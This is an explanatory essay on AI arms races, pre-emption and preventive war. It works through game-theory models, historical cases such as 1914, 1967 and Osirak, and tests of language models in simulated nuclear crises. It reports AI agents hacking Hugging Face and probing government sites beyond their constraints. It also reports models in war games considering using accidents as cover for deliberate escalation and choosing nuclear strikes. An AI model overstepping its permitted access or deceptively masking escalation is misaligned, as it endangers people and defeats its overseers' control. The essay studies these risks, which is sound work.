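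Spying or openness could therefore make a close race more dangerous, although it would let a team with a large lead slow down. The percentages are not forecasts, because nobody can measure capability and safety on a common scale. The model also does not account for teams that would rather stay out of the race. It treats a disaster as no worse than losing to a hated rival, so it would not fit a government that feared human extinction more than defeat.

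### RAND's two-state game

Abraham and colleagues model the contest for AGI as a game in which two states each choose between caution and racing. The state that gets AGI first receives A and the other receives B. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one races, the cautious state comes first with probability x, which is less than a half. If either races, both bear the same expected loss from catastrophe, c. For example, a 10 per cent chance of losing 100 counts as a loss of 10.

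Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3. If both states are cautious, each expects the average of 100 and 20, which is 60. A state that races alone expects 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20, or 76, minus c.

| The state's choice | Its rival's choice | The state's payoff | If c = 10 | If c = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caution | Caution | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Racing | Caution | 76 − c | 66 | 51 |
| Racing | Racing | 60 − c | 50 | 35 |
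| Caution | Racing | 44 − c | 34 | 19 |

When c is 10, racing pays more whatever the rival does, so both race and get 50, although both could have had 60. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. When c is 25, racing against a cautious rival lowers a state's payoff from 60 to 51. Mutual caution is then a Nash equilibrium, but so is mutual racing, because a state facing a racer still gets 35 by racing and only 19 by holding back. This is a coordination game, in which each state wants to do what the other does. The boundary between the two games lies at

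c = (0.5 − x)(A − B)

which is 16 here. A smaller first-mover advantage lowers the boundary, so a smaller danger is enough to make mutual caution stable.

In the coordination game, a state's choice depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to hold back. If that chance is q and the cost is c, caution is better when q is greater than 16 ÷ c. A state must be more than 64 per cent confident in its rival's caution if c is 25, but only more than 16 per cent confident if c is 100. If c is below 16, caution is the worse choice even when the rival is certain to hold back.

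Development takes years, so Abraham and colleagues also repeat the game until AGI arrives. In each round, AGI fails to arrive with probability p, and the states then earn something from the AI they already have. Suppose each earns 5 a round if both are cautious and 4 if both race, while a state that races alone earns 7. Each threatens to race forever if the other cheats. With c at 10 and p at 0.9, staying cautious is worth 105 and cheating about 90. Cheating is worth less because the rival will probably have time to respond before AGI arrives. With p at 0.2, caution is worth about 61 and cheating about 64. States would therefore find an agreement easier to keep while AGI seemed distant, provided each could tell when the other had started to race.

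### When the size of the catastrophe stops mattering

In RAND's game, a state that is certain its rival will race gets 60 − c by racing too and 44 − c by staying cautious, where c is the harm it suffers from a catastrophe. Both states suffer the catastrophe whoever causes it, so c is subtracted from both payoffs and racing is better by 16 however large c is. Tan (2026) calls this the cancellation effect and builds a model around it in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*.

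In Tan's model, states decide when to deploy AGI. Suppose deploying reduces a state's payoff by 10, the first state to deploy takes the whole prize, and there is a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe in which each state loses 200. If the prize is worth 40, a state that deploys first expects 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 200 − 10, which is −18. If its rival deploys first instead, it expects −40. It therefore deploys first, even though it expects a net loss.

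Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". In the example, it runs from 12.5, where leading becomes better than following, to 62.5, where deployment becomes worth its risks. If the loss from a catastrophe were 1,000 instead of 200, the lower limit would stay at 12.5 and the upper limit would rise to 262.5. A worse catastrophe widens the range in which states deploy against their own interest. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a state that does not attack can expect to avoid war, so the prospect of a more destructive war gives it a stronger reason to wait.

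The result depends on the rival being certain to deploy. If neither state deploys in the example, each gets zero, which is better than −18. Tan accepts that the model describes a race already under way, whereas Abraham and colleagues also consider states that have not yet chosen. With the RAND numbers, if a state sees even a 10 per cent chance that its rival will hold back, caution is the better choice once the loss from catastrophe exceeds 160. The size of the catastrophe is irrelevant only if the state is certain that its rival will deploy.

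Both models also assume that a second racer does not make the catastrophe more likely or severe, which Abraham and colleagues list as a limitation. If the second racer adds more than 16 to the shared cost, a state does better to stay out of a race that the other has begun. Suppose one racer imposes a cost of 10 and two impose 30. A state facing a racer then gets 30 by racing and 34 by holding back, but it still gets 66 by racing alone. Each state would want to be the only racer. Game theorists call this a game of chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. The danger is that both may race, each hoping the other will give way.

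A second racer could easily add to the danger. Two hurried programmes create more chances for an accident than one, and each may copy the other's shortcuts. Nobody knows whether the added danger would be large enough to justify staying out of the race, because that depends on how much of the danger comes from the first racer alone.

### Does it matter who wins?

In RAND's game, the states suffer the full catastrophe loss, c, if either of them races, even if the cautious one gets AGI first. That is reasonable if the main danger is a war or an accident along the way. If the danger lies in the finished system, a cautious winner should prevent it. If the states instead suffer c only when a racer wins, a cautious state facing a racer expects 44 − 0.7c, because it has a 30 per cent chance of getting AGI first with a safer system. Racing in response is then better only if c is below about 53. Above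 that, caution is best whatever the rival does, and the cancellation effect disappears.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use a similar assumption. In their model a state either races, which gives a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses, which removes the risk but slows it down. A safe win is worth 1, and C is how bad a catastrophe would be on the same scale. They find four possible situations, which they call strategic worlds:

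- In "Preemption", both states race.
- In "Trust", each will pause if it expects the other to.
- In "Safe Harmony", both pause whatever they expect.
- In "Subversion", the leader pauses while the weaker state races.

Their equations give the following boundaries for two evenly matched states. The states are in the world of Trust between the two figures in each row.

| Assumptions | Both race if C is below | Both pause if C is above |
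|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, capability largely decides the race | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, luck matters more | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30 per cent of the prize, capability largely decides | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Both states therefore pause if they think a catastrophe would be about nine times as bad as victory would be good, even when the winner takes everything. The boundaries in the second row are lower because uncertainty about the technology makes a sprint less likely to decide the outcome. Sharing the prize also makes a pause more likely, and Roussel and colleagues note that Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager reached a similar result in a 2024 study of information in technology races.

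Subversion is the most worrying case for a state that hopes to use its lead to be careful. Suppose the leader's advantage is 0.2, slightly more than the 0.15 a state gains in speed by racing, and C is 2. With the other assumptions in the first row, the leader does best to pause, while the weaker state does best to race because cutting corners is its only real hope of catching up. The leader still has a 62 per cent chance of winning, but its caution protects everyone only if it wins.

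The evidence behind the numbers is thin. Roussel and colleagues base the 15 per cent on surveys in which experts estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe without comparing a race with a pause. In the model, a state that pauses can still get superintelligence first, so a "pause" is not a complete stop. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven contributors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

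Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as a serious danger, citing polls, experts' statements and the AI safety institutes that several countries founded from 2023. Those are signs of concern, but governments can found an institute without slowing AI development. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump in September 2026: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

### The case for racing

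The simplest argument for racing is that somebody will build superintelligence, and that letting a hostile state have it first would be intolerable. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that superintelligence would give its owners complete dominance over everyone else. The same year the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, made national leadership in AI a central aim.

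Katzke and Futerman use an example to show why even a frightened government might race. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one and then either lose control of it or dominate everyone. If American leaders think these outcomes are equally bad, they will race, because that carries the lower risk.

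That calculation takes China's 20 per cent as given and leaves out how China might respond to an American project. If the project brought a 10 per cent chance of an equally bad war, the total risk would be about 19 per cent, and almost all the benefit of racing would be gone.

Aschenbrenner also argued that racing could make AI safer, because a country with a "healthy lead" could use part of it for extra safety work at the most dangerous moment, then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. The model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman partly supports him, since a team that is further ahead can take more precautions and still stay ahead. But teams in that model already have their capability, whereas a state that gains its lead by skipping safety work may have to use the lead to make up for it, and its rival may speed up in the meantime.

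The leading American companies have been much closer to one another than to their Chinese rivals. A company that stopped for three months to improve safety would fall behind another American company long before China caught up. The United States could use its lead over China to improve safety only if the government or the companies themselves arranged for all of them to slow down together.

Each government may also believe that it is the more careful one, which gives it an extra reason to race that Tan calls a "saviour premium". In the earlier example, a state that thinks its own AGI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, and its rival's only 60 per cent, would gain 40 just by keeping the rival from deploying. That is enough to make it deploy first even if the prize is worthless. Both governments can believe this at once, although they cannot both be right, and the more a government fears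 catastrophe, the more reason this belief gives it to hurry.

### The case against

The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states understand this. Katzke and Futerman argue that these same assumptions make a race self-defeating. A rival that expects the advantage to be decisive has a strong reason to attack the programme before it succeeds. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its makers' survival if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge would have as much power over their own country as over its enemies, which could end the democracy that the race was meant to protect.

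Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, a coordination game in which the best outcome for each state is mutual restraint. They illustrate it with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a race and 0 for being left behind. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one in nine chance that its rival will do the same. In RAND's game with c at 25, the threshold was 64 per cent. Both are coordination games, so that label is little guide to how much trust restraint requires. Katzke and Futerman's threshold is low because they think even the winner of a race would gain very little.

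The argument is strongest against people who expect the winner to gain complete dominance, because Katzke and Futerman base their case against racing on that assumption. Someone who wants only a useful lead, such as a few months' advantage in cyber weapons, has not accepted it. Such a lead would not threaten a nuclear-armed rival's independence, so the rival would have less reason to attack. But there is also less reason to take large risks for a smaller advantage. A government that justifies its hurry by the prospect of complete dominance should assess the dangers on the same assumption.

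Rendall and colleagues group the dangers differently. Two, being overtaken by a rival and setting off a war, are familiar from earlier arms races. The third, losing control of AI, is new, and a race makes it worse by taking time and money from safety research and by making it harder for scientists in the two countries to work together. Rendall and colleagues cite the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as evidence that AI systems already break rules meant to constrain them. The incident shows that control can fail under test conditions, but not how often a race would cause such failures or whether they would become catastrophic.

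Rendall and colleagues' reply to Aschenbrenner concentrates on what would happen after an American victory. His plan works only if China lets the United States reach superintelligence without attacking, and then either accepts an American safety regime or can be disarmed without unbearable harm. The American government must also care about such a regime, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the current government does. These objections are more damaging than the general point that racing is risky, because they apply even if the United States wins.

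Unilateral restraint is still unsafe. In RAND's game, a cautious state facing a determined racer loses 16 points by holding back. The critics want both sides to hold back, which requires each state to know what the other is doing. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic that states can know this, because they expect a superintelligence project to look different from ordinary civilian AI. That seems doubtful if both use the same data centres and general-purpose models, as they do now.

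### Speed or ambiguity

Kreps and Brundage disagree about whether slower development would be safer. Kreps argues in *Racing toward clarity* that faster development could make the world more stable by shortening the ambiguous period before AGI. Brundage's chapter, *Unbridled AI competition invites disaster*, argues that competition itself is dangerous because it encourages developers to drop precautions.

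Kreps has a point about fear of the unknown. The Manhattan Project might have taken a different course if its leaders had known in 1942 what they learned in 1944. But her argument assumes that clearer information calms people, and whether it does depends on what they learn. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, teams that discover they are nearly level take fewer precautions than teams that know nothing. Tan expects reliable monitoring to reassure states while AGI is distant, but to make them speed up once one sees that the other is about to build it.

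Faster progress also removes some of the conditions for restraint. In RAND's repeated game, states could sustain caution when AGI was unlikely to arrive in any one round, but not when it was likely to arrive before they could punish a cheat. Faster progress would end Kreps's ambiguous period sooner, but it would also bring states sooner to the stage when agreements are hardest to keep. Slower development with better information about rivals would reduce the ambiguity without that drawback, at least until one side came close to finishing.

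## Pre-emption: striking first in a crisis

Fear of a rival can make a state hurry its research and, in a crisis, attack first. The American economist Thomas Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two sides that both prefer peace could reach war by reasoning about each other's fears. The study became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published 1960). In Schelling's example, a householder with a gun comes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar simply leave. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows that the other has the same reason to shoot.

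### Reciprocal fear in numbers

Suppose State A and State B are in a crisis and either could attack at any moment. If neither strikes, each loses nothing. If one strikes while the other waits, the attacker loses 20 and the victim loses 100. If both strike, each loses 60. Neither would attack if it were certain the other would wait, because peace is the best outcome for both.

A cannot be certain whether B will attack. If p is the chance that B will, A expects to lose 100p by waiting and 20 + 40p by striking, so striking is better when p is more than one-third. Schelling expressed the same rule by comparing the two possible mistakes. If A strikes when B would have held back, A loses 20 instead of nothing. If A waits and B attacks, A loses 100 instead of 60, a difference of 40. A should therefore strike when the odds of an attack are better than 20 to 40, which means a chance of more than one-third.

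Schelling found that A's fear of B's fear of A, and so on, does not build up if both sides know the chances and calculate coolly. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that B attacks for reasons of its own, perhaps because a reckless general takes over. A expects to lose 20 by waiting and 28 by striking, so it waits. B can work this out and has nothing to fear, so the risk stays at 20 per cent. If the chance is 40 per cent, A expects to lose 40 by waiting and 36 by striking, so it strikes. B can work that out too and strikes in order to lose 60 instead of 100, which turns a 40 per cent risk into a certain war.

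A long crisis is more dangerous than a short one because small daily risks add up. If B has a 5 per cent chance of attacking unprovoked each day and the crisis has four days left, A expects to lose about 18.5 by waiting and 22 by attacking at once. With five days left, A expects to lose about 22.6 by waiting, so attacking at once is slightly better.

Each side's fear does increase the other's when people or machines react to danger instead of calculating. Schelling's householder may shoot out of nervousness, which makes the burglar more nervous. Warning systems can have the same effect. A government that fears an attack may tell its officers to respond to weaker evidence, so they will miss fewer real attacks but act on more false alarms. The other side then faces a greater risk of a mistaken attack and may start acting on weaker evidence itself. Suppose each side starts with a 5 per cent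 chance of attacking by mistake and adds half of the risk it sees in the other. Both end up at 10 per cent. If each adds nine-tenths, both end up at 50 per cent, well above the one-third at which a deliberate attack becomes worthwhile.

### Crisis stability

Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first, even when war seems near. States can improve it by making surprise attacks less effective. Suppose A and B harden their bases and add spare communications. A side that waits and is struck then loses 70 instead of 100, and a side that strikes first loses 50 instead of 20 because its victim can retaliate more strongly. If both strike, each still loses 60. Attacking by mistake adds 50 to A's losses, while waiting by mistake adds only 10, so A should strike only if it thinks the chance of an attack is more than five-sixths. Most false alarms would leave A much less certain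 than that.

A state can also gain by visibly reducing its own ability to launch a surprise attack. If state B knows that state A cannot disarm it by surprise, B has less reason to attack out of fear, which makes A safer too. Schelling compares this to two distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, since otherwise they cannot do business.

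The same reasoning can count against disarmament. Schelling judged a missile treaty by how many missiles would survive a first strike. A low limit could make an attack tempting by leaving too few to retaliate, so a higher limit could be safer.

### July 1914 and June 1967

The start of the First World War is the standard example of reciprocal fear. In July 1914 Europe's general staffs believed that calling up their troops a few days late could lose them the opening campaign. Joseph Joffre, the French chief of staff, warned his government that each day's delay would mean losing 15 to 20 kilometres of territory. Germany planned to defeat France before Russia could deploy its full army, so Russia's general mobilisation on 30 July left German leaders feeling that they had little time. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August and invaded Belgium on 4 August.

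Other parts of the story fit pre-emption less well. France gave up a little military advantage by keeping its troops ten kilometres behind the border, partly so that Britain would see Germany as the aggressor. German leaders also feared that Russia would grow stronger over the following years, which is a reason for preventive war rather than pre-emption. And the generals acted on a threshold that was far too low, because the advantage they saw in attacking was largely an illusion. The German offensive failed, and trenches and machine guns then favoured the defender for years.

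In 1967 the advantage of striking first was real. During May, Egypt moved its army into Sinai, expelled United Nations peacekeepers and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. On 5 June Israeli aircraft destroyed most of Egypt's air force within hours, largely on the ground, and Israel won the war in six days. It is much less clear whether Egypt was about to attack. Menachem Begin, who had been a minister at the time, said in 1982 that the Egyptian deployments did not prove that it was. Schelling's calculation shows why Israel might have attacked anyway, since a government that gains so much from surprise can have reason to strike first without believing that an enemy attack is likely. Israel also could not keep its reservists mobilised for long without crippling its economy, so it could not wait indefinitely even if Egypt did not attack.

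### Why pre-emptive wars are rare

In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter examined the wars between states since 1816 and found only three that were pre-emptive: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and the war of 1967. He argued that even these had other causes. In his view, leaders rarely pre-empt because a government that fears war will usually look for a way to avoid it, and because attacking first hurts them politically, at home and among possible allies. In 1973, for example, Israeli Prime Minister Golda Meir was warned hours ahead that Egypt and Syria would attack, but she refused to strike first, mainly because she feared losing American support.

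Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War*, part of an online course, gives a more general reason. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and war costs each of them 20. Each expects 30 from fighting, so both would prefer any settlement that gives each side between 30 and 70. If striking first raises a state's chance of winning to 60 per cent, each expects 40 from attacking, and the acceptable settlements shrink to between 40 and 60. If the attacker's chance rises above 70 per cent, there is no settlement that both prefer to striking first. War usually costs too much for the advantage of surprise to rule out every settlement, but a smaller advantage still leaves less room for a deal when the states are also quarrelling about something else.

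*Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* estimates that 29 per cent of 79 major interstate wars since the Napoleonic Wars were pre-emptive or preventive, with a share of 30 to 39 per cent after 1945. These figures are much higher than Reiter's but do not directly contradict his, because they combine the two kinds of war. If his count is roughly right, most of these wars were preventive.

A count of wars also leaves out the crises that never became wars. Governments may have settled some of them early because they feared a surprise attack. The nuclear powers spent heavily on submarines and hardened silos so that no rival would gain from striking first. If deterrence prevented the most dangerous cases, Reiter's finding is reassuring only while the deterrent forces remain secure. An AI-enabled weapon that threatened those forces would weaken one of the reasons pre-emptive wars have been rare.

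### Fragile weapons and faster decisions

Jervis thought that technology favouring attack both worsens the security dilemma and makes war more likely, as Fearon (1997) recounts in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*. A cyber weapon can add to the danger because a software fix or an enemy attack can easily disable it. Suppose A's weapon would do so much damage that A loses only 10 by striking first, but loses 110 if it is struck first, because it loses the weapon as well. If both strike, each still loses 60. A then does better to strike if it puts the chance of an enemy strike above one-sixth, down from one-third.

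This assumes that the attack leaves B unable to do much in return, which would be false if B retaliated with nuclear weapons. A fragile cyber weapon is therefore most destabilising if it appears to threaten B's nuclear command network, or if A's leaders believe that B would not use nuclear weapons in response to a blackout.

AI may also leave less time to decide. Michael Horowitz argued in *When Speed Kills* (2019) that a state has more reason to strike first if it expects to lose quickly once fighting starts. A short deadline also makes false alarms harder to catch, as it does under launch on warning. But AI could allow more time if it recognised real attacks earlier or ruled out false ones faster. Schelling's trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms applies to a warning system of a given quality, and a better system can reduce both.

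A government short of time may let machines decide. Horowitz, Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green argued in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) that states are more likely to accept risky automation when they fear losing their ability to retaliate. Automating a nuclear threat can also make it more credible because it leaves humans less control, according to experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz that Kenneth Payne cites in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). The added credibility is an advantage only as long as the machine makes no mistakes.

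*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. These promises do not cover the software used to assess the situation or list a president's options. If an AI system reports an attack with high confidence and the president has five minutes to decide, human control may mean little more than approving the system's conclusion.

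### When an accident looks like an attack

An intrusion into a computer network is harder to interpret than a missile launch. The intruder may be a spy, a criminal or a soldier preparing for war, and all three may use the same methods. In 2026 AI agents became another possible source of intrusions. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, and the Associated Press reported in September that they had also probed American government sites over the summer. These incidents happened because a company failed to control its agents, not because a state ordered an attack.

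Suppose agents from a laboratory in State A escape a test in the same way during a crisis, and enter a network that serves B's early-warning radars. Before the intrusion, B put the chance that A was about to attack at 10 per cent. B's analysts think they would see such an intrusion 80 per cent of the time if A were preparing to strike, and 10 per cent of the time otherwise. Updating B's estimate with Bayes' rule raises it to about 47 per cent, which is above the one-third threshold in the original example, even though A's government has taken no action.

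If such accidents became common, B's analysts might expect to see an intrusion 40 per cent of the time even when A had no plans to attack. Seeing one would then raise their estimate of the chance of an attack to only about 18 per cent. But a real attacker could exploit this, since B would be more likely to dismiss the first signs as another laboratory's mistake. After an accident, A could tell B at once what had happened, but B would have to decide whether to believe it.

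The danger also depends on what B's forces must do when they receive a warning. In 1960 *Air Force Magazine* introduced Schelling's *Meteors, Mischief, and War* with a call for forces that need not go off "like a match in a fireworks factory" at a warning. If B's forces can survive an attack, B has time to investigate an intrusion before deciding what to do.

### Language models in simulated crises

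If governments use language models as advisers, it matters how the models behave when war seems near. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test. In each game, eight copies of one model each governed an invented nation for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. Rivera and colleagues tested five models, ten times each, in three scenarios, which opened with no conflict, an invasion or a cyberattack.

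Each action scored from −2 for a peaceful gesture to 60 for a nuclear strike. In the scenario without an initial conflict, the average score for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rose from about 10 to 26 per turn over the game. Nuclear strikes made up about 0.2 per cent of actions by GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2, and 7 per cent of those by a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. The standard GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 launched none. Opening the game with a cyberattack had no consistent effect. GPT-4's average score was slightly higher than in the scenario without a conflict, and GPT-3.5's was lower.

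In one game, GPT-3.5's stated reason for a full nuclear attack was a neighbour's new nuclear weapons. This reasoning is closer to preventive than pre-emptive, because it did not include a claim that the neighbour was about to strike. Rivera and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept. Its simulated world is simplified, and its results may depend on how the prompts were worded. The models are also several generations old, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

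Payne tested three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, as leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games with a total of 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They chose at the same time, so each had to guess what the other would do. To simulate accidents, the program sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one and told only the side that had made the move. At least one accident happened in 86 per cent of the games, and some models considered using their own accidents as cover for deliberate escalation.

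At least one side reached the level of a tactical nuclear strike or higher in 95 per cent of the games. Some of the higher levels were threats against cities, not strikes, so this figure may overstate actual use. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and accidents twice pushed GPT-5.2 into it from a lesser but already extreme action. No model ever made a concession, although eight of the 30 available actions were concessions. After a nuclear-level action, including threats, the opponent backed down only a quarter of the time.

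GPT-5.2 reached the tactical nuclear level in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. In the timing model for cyber weapons, a state with a temporary advantage was similarly most willing to attack just before the advantage ran out. But Payne's deadlines came with different scenarios, some of which threatened the destruction of the state, so he could not fully separate the effect of time from that of the stakes.

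In the scenario closest to Schelling's problem, both players read that the enemy might launch within hours and that whoever struck first would probably survive and dominate. Gemini chose all-out war by the fourth turn of one game. In another, Claude began by pulling its forces back, citing significant gaps in its intelligence and the risk that acting on a mistake could start the war it feared. A decision to strike is weak evidence that a model is aggressive by nature, because the prompt described striking first as an advantage. Payne's scoring also generally gave territory to whichever side escalated further. The 21 games are too few to measure small differences between models, and newer versions have since replaced every model tested.

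Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, ran a much larger test. They gave eight models 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers, but recommended threatening to use them in 8 to 22 per cent. The models look far more restrained than Payne's, partly because he counted games rather than individual decisions. Each of his games involved about 31 decisions across both players. If each decision had an independent 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, nearly half of all games would include at least one.

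The test by Jensen and colleagues has its own limits. The models answered single multiple-choice questions, faced no opponent and could not see the results of their advice. The test also included no human experts for comparison. For a government, the most useful finding may be that the advice often changed when the question was repeated. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same escalation question five times, the model gave the same answer every time in only 43 per cent of cases. In 24 per cent, it recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. An official who had time to ask only once would not know how much the answer depended on chance.

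## Preventive attack: striking before a rival pulls ahead

Even without a crisis, a government that expects years of peace may launch a preventive attack because it thinks war now is better than the terms it would have to accept later. In Schelling's problem, by contrast, each side fears an attack within hours or days.

### The commitment problem

War is usually destructive enough that both sides would prefer some settlement to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives the commitment problem as one reason governments sometimes fail to reach one. A state that is growing stronger cannot guarantee that it won't exploit its strength later. Its rival may attack even if it expects no invasion, because it fears the peace it will have to accept once the balance of power has shifted.

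Suppose State B is stronger today, but State A's AI programme will reverse that within a few years. In each of two periods, the states divide a prize worth 1. If they fight in the first period, the winner keeps both prizes. B would have a 0.8 chance of winning a war now and a 0.1 chance later, and each state loses 0.2 if they fight.

If B attacks now, it expects 0.8 × 2 − 0.2, or 1.4. If it keeps the peace, A can offer it at most the whole first-period prize, worth 1. In the second period, war would be worth 0.1 − 0.2, or −0.1, to B. B could no longer gain by fighting, so A would have no reason to give it anything. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 to B, and B attacks.

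The war is bad for A too, because A expects only 0.2 × 2 − 0.2, or 0.2, from fighting. If A gave B the whole first prize and half of the second, B would have 1.5 and A would have 0.5, so both would do better than by fighting. A would promise this today, but when the time came to hand over half of the second prize, A would be strong enough to refuse, and B can foresee that. Even a sincere promise may not help, since another government may be in office by then.

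Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that large, rapid shifts in power cause this kind of failure, because the rising state cannot offer enough today to make up for what its rival will lose. A smaller shift would leave room for a deal. If B's chance of winning fell only to 0.7, fighting in the second period would still be worth 0.5 to B, so A would have to concede at least that much. Peace could then be worth up to 1.5 to B, and B would not attack.

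The prospect of a damaging war also favours peace. If war did B damage worth 1, as it might against a nuclear power, attacking now would be worth only 0.6 to B, and A could satisfy B by giving it most of the first prize. With the original fall in strength, B gains by attacking only if the damage to it is less than 0.6.

Nuclear weapons may not deter B from attacking if it fears something worse than a bad bargain. Suppose B thinks that A, once far ahead, would overthrow its government, at a further loss to B of 0.5. Peace would then be worth at most 0.5 to B, and B would prefer even the war with losses of 1.

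### Attacking on suspicion

So far, B has known that A was about to pull ahead. *Known Unknowns* (2014), by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, examines what happens when B does not know. It points out that most large, rapid shifts in military power come from weapons programmes that governments choose to start. If A knew that B would notice a programme at once and attack, A would gain nothing by starting one, so there would be no programme and no war. But if A can keep a programme secret, it may hope to finish before B notices, and B may attack without proof because it knows A is tempted to try.

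In the two-period case, B might attack with little proof that A has a secret programme. If A has no programme, B's chance of winning stays at 0.8, and peace could be worth up to 1.6 to B. If A has one, peace is worth at most 1.0. War is worth 1.4 either way, so B does better to attack if it puts the chance of a programme above one-third, even if it thinks A probably doesn't have one.

The more B would lose by going to war, the stronger the evidence it needs before attacking. If that loss is 0.4 instead of 0.2, the threshold rises to one-half, and at 0.5 it is two-thirds. Debs and Monteiro concluded that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely they are to hit states that are not arming. Their main example was the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, after which inspectors found no active programme for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

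Satellites can photograph an AI programme's data centres but cannot show what its models can do. According to *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the American research institute IAPS, China is likely to follow American AI closely because American laboratories probably cannot keep Chinese intelligence out. The paper also notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Chinese leaders could therefore know a great deal about an American project and still see no reason to attack it.

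AI also differs from the programmes that Debs and Monteiro had in mind because companies develop most of it for commercial reasons. A could give up a secret bomb project without much harm to its economy, but it could not easily stop improving AI. B's threat to attack might therefore fail to deter A, and B would then have to decide whether to carry it out.

RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* points out that uncertainty about AGI can push leaders either way. Leaders who doubt that AGI would be decisive have a reason to wait, but if they are unsure how close a rival is, they may have a reason to hurry, since proof may come too late.

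### Israel's attack on Osirak

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it began operating. Israel's government believed Iraq would use the reactor to make material for nuclear bombs, and Iraq could not convincingly promise never to use a bomb against Israel. Prime Minister Menachem Begin also thought time was short, because bombing a working reactor could spread radioactive material over Baghdad.

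Israel faced few consequences for the attack. Iraq was already at war with Iran and could do almost nothing in return. The United Nations Security Council condemned the raid, and the United States briefly held back some fighter aircraft that Israel had ordered.

A raid of this kind settles much less than the war in the two-period case, because it affects only the chance that the rival gets its weapon. In the two-period case, B's position in the second period is worth 0.6 if A has not pulled ahead and nothing if it has. If B loses 0.1 by raiding, the raid is worth making only if it lowers A's chance of success by more than about 17 percentage points.

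Scholars disagree about whether the attack on Osirak lowered Iraq's chance of getting a bomb. Its defenders point out that Iraq never replaced the reactor and still had no bomb when the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended its nuclear programme. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a Norwegian political scientist, used Iraqi sources to argue the opposite in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011). She found that before the raid Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to build a bomb but had no organised weapons programme. French technicians and international inspectors would also have made it hard to misuse the reactor unnoticed. After the raid Saddam Hussein ordered a secret weapons programme with far more staff and money, and foreign intelligence missed much of it.

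Braut-Hegghammer makes a strong case that the raid made Iraq more determined. It is harder to know what Saddam would have done with a working reactor during a long war with Iran, so the raid may have closed one route to a bomb while pushing him to try harder on another. The calculation depends on which effect was larger. If the raid cut Iraq's chance of getting a bomb from 40 to 20 per cent, Israel gained 0.12 from the lower risk and lost 0.1 from the strike itself. If the raid raised the chance to 50 per cent, Israel lost the same 0.1 and a further 0.06 from the higher risk.

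An AI programme would probably be harder to set back than Iraq's nuclear programme, because a laboratory can keep copies of a trained model in several places. Destroying a data centre would slow the training of the next model, but the researchers would still have their existing model and a new reason to work in secret.

### American plans against China's bomb

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy saw a Chinese nuclear bomb as a grave danger. That July, he told Averell Harriman, his negotiator at the test ban talks in Moscow, to find out whether the Soviet Union would act against China's nuclear programme or accept American action. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev showed no interest. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson recount the episode from declassified records in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000).

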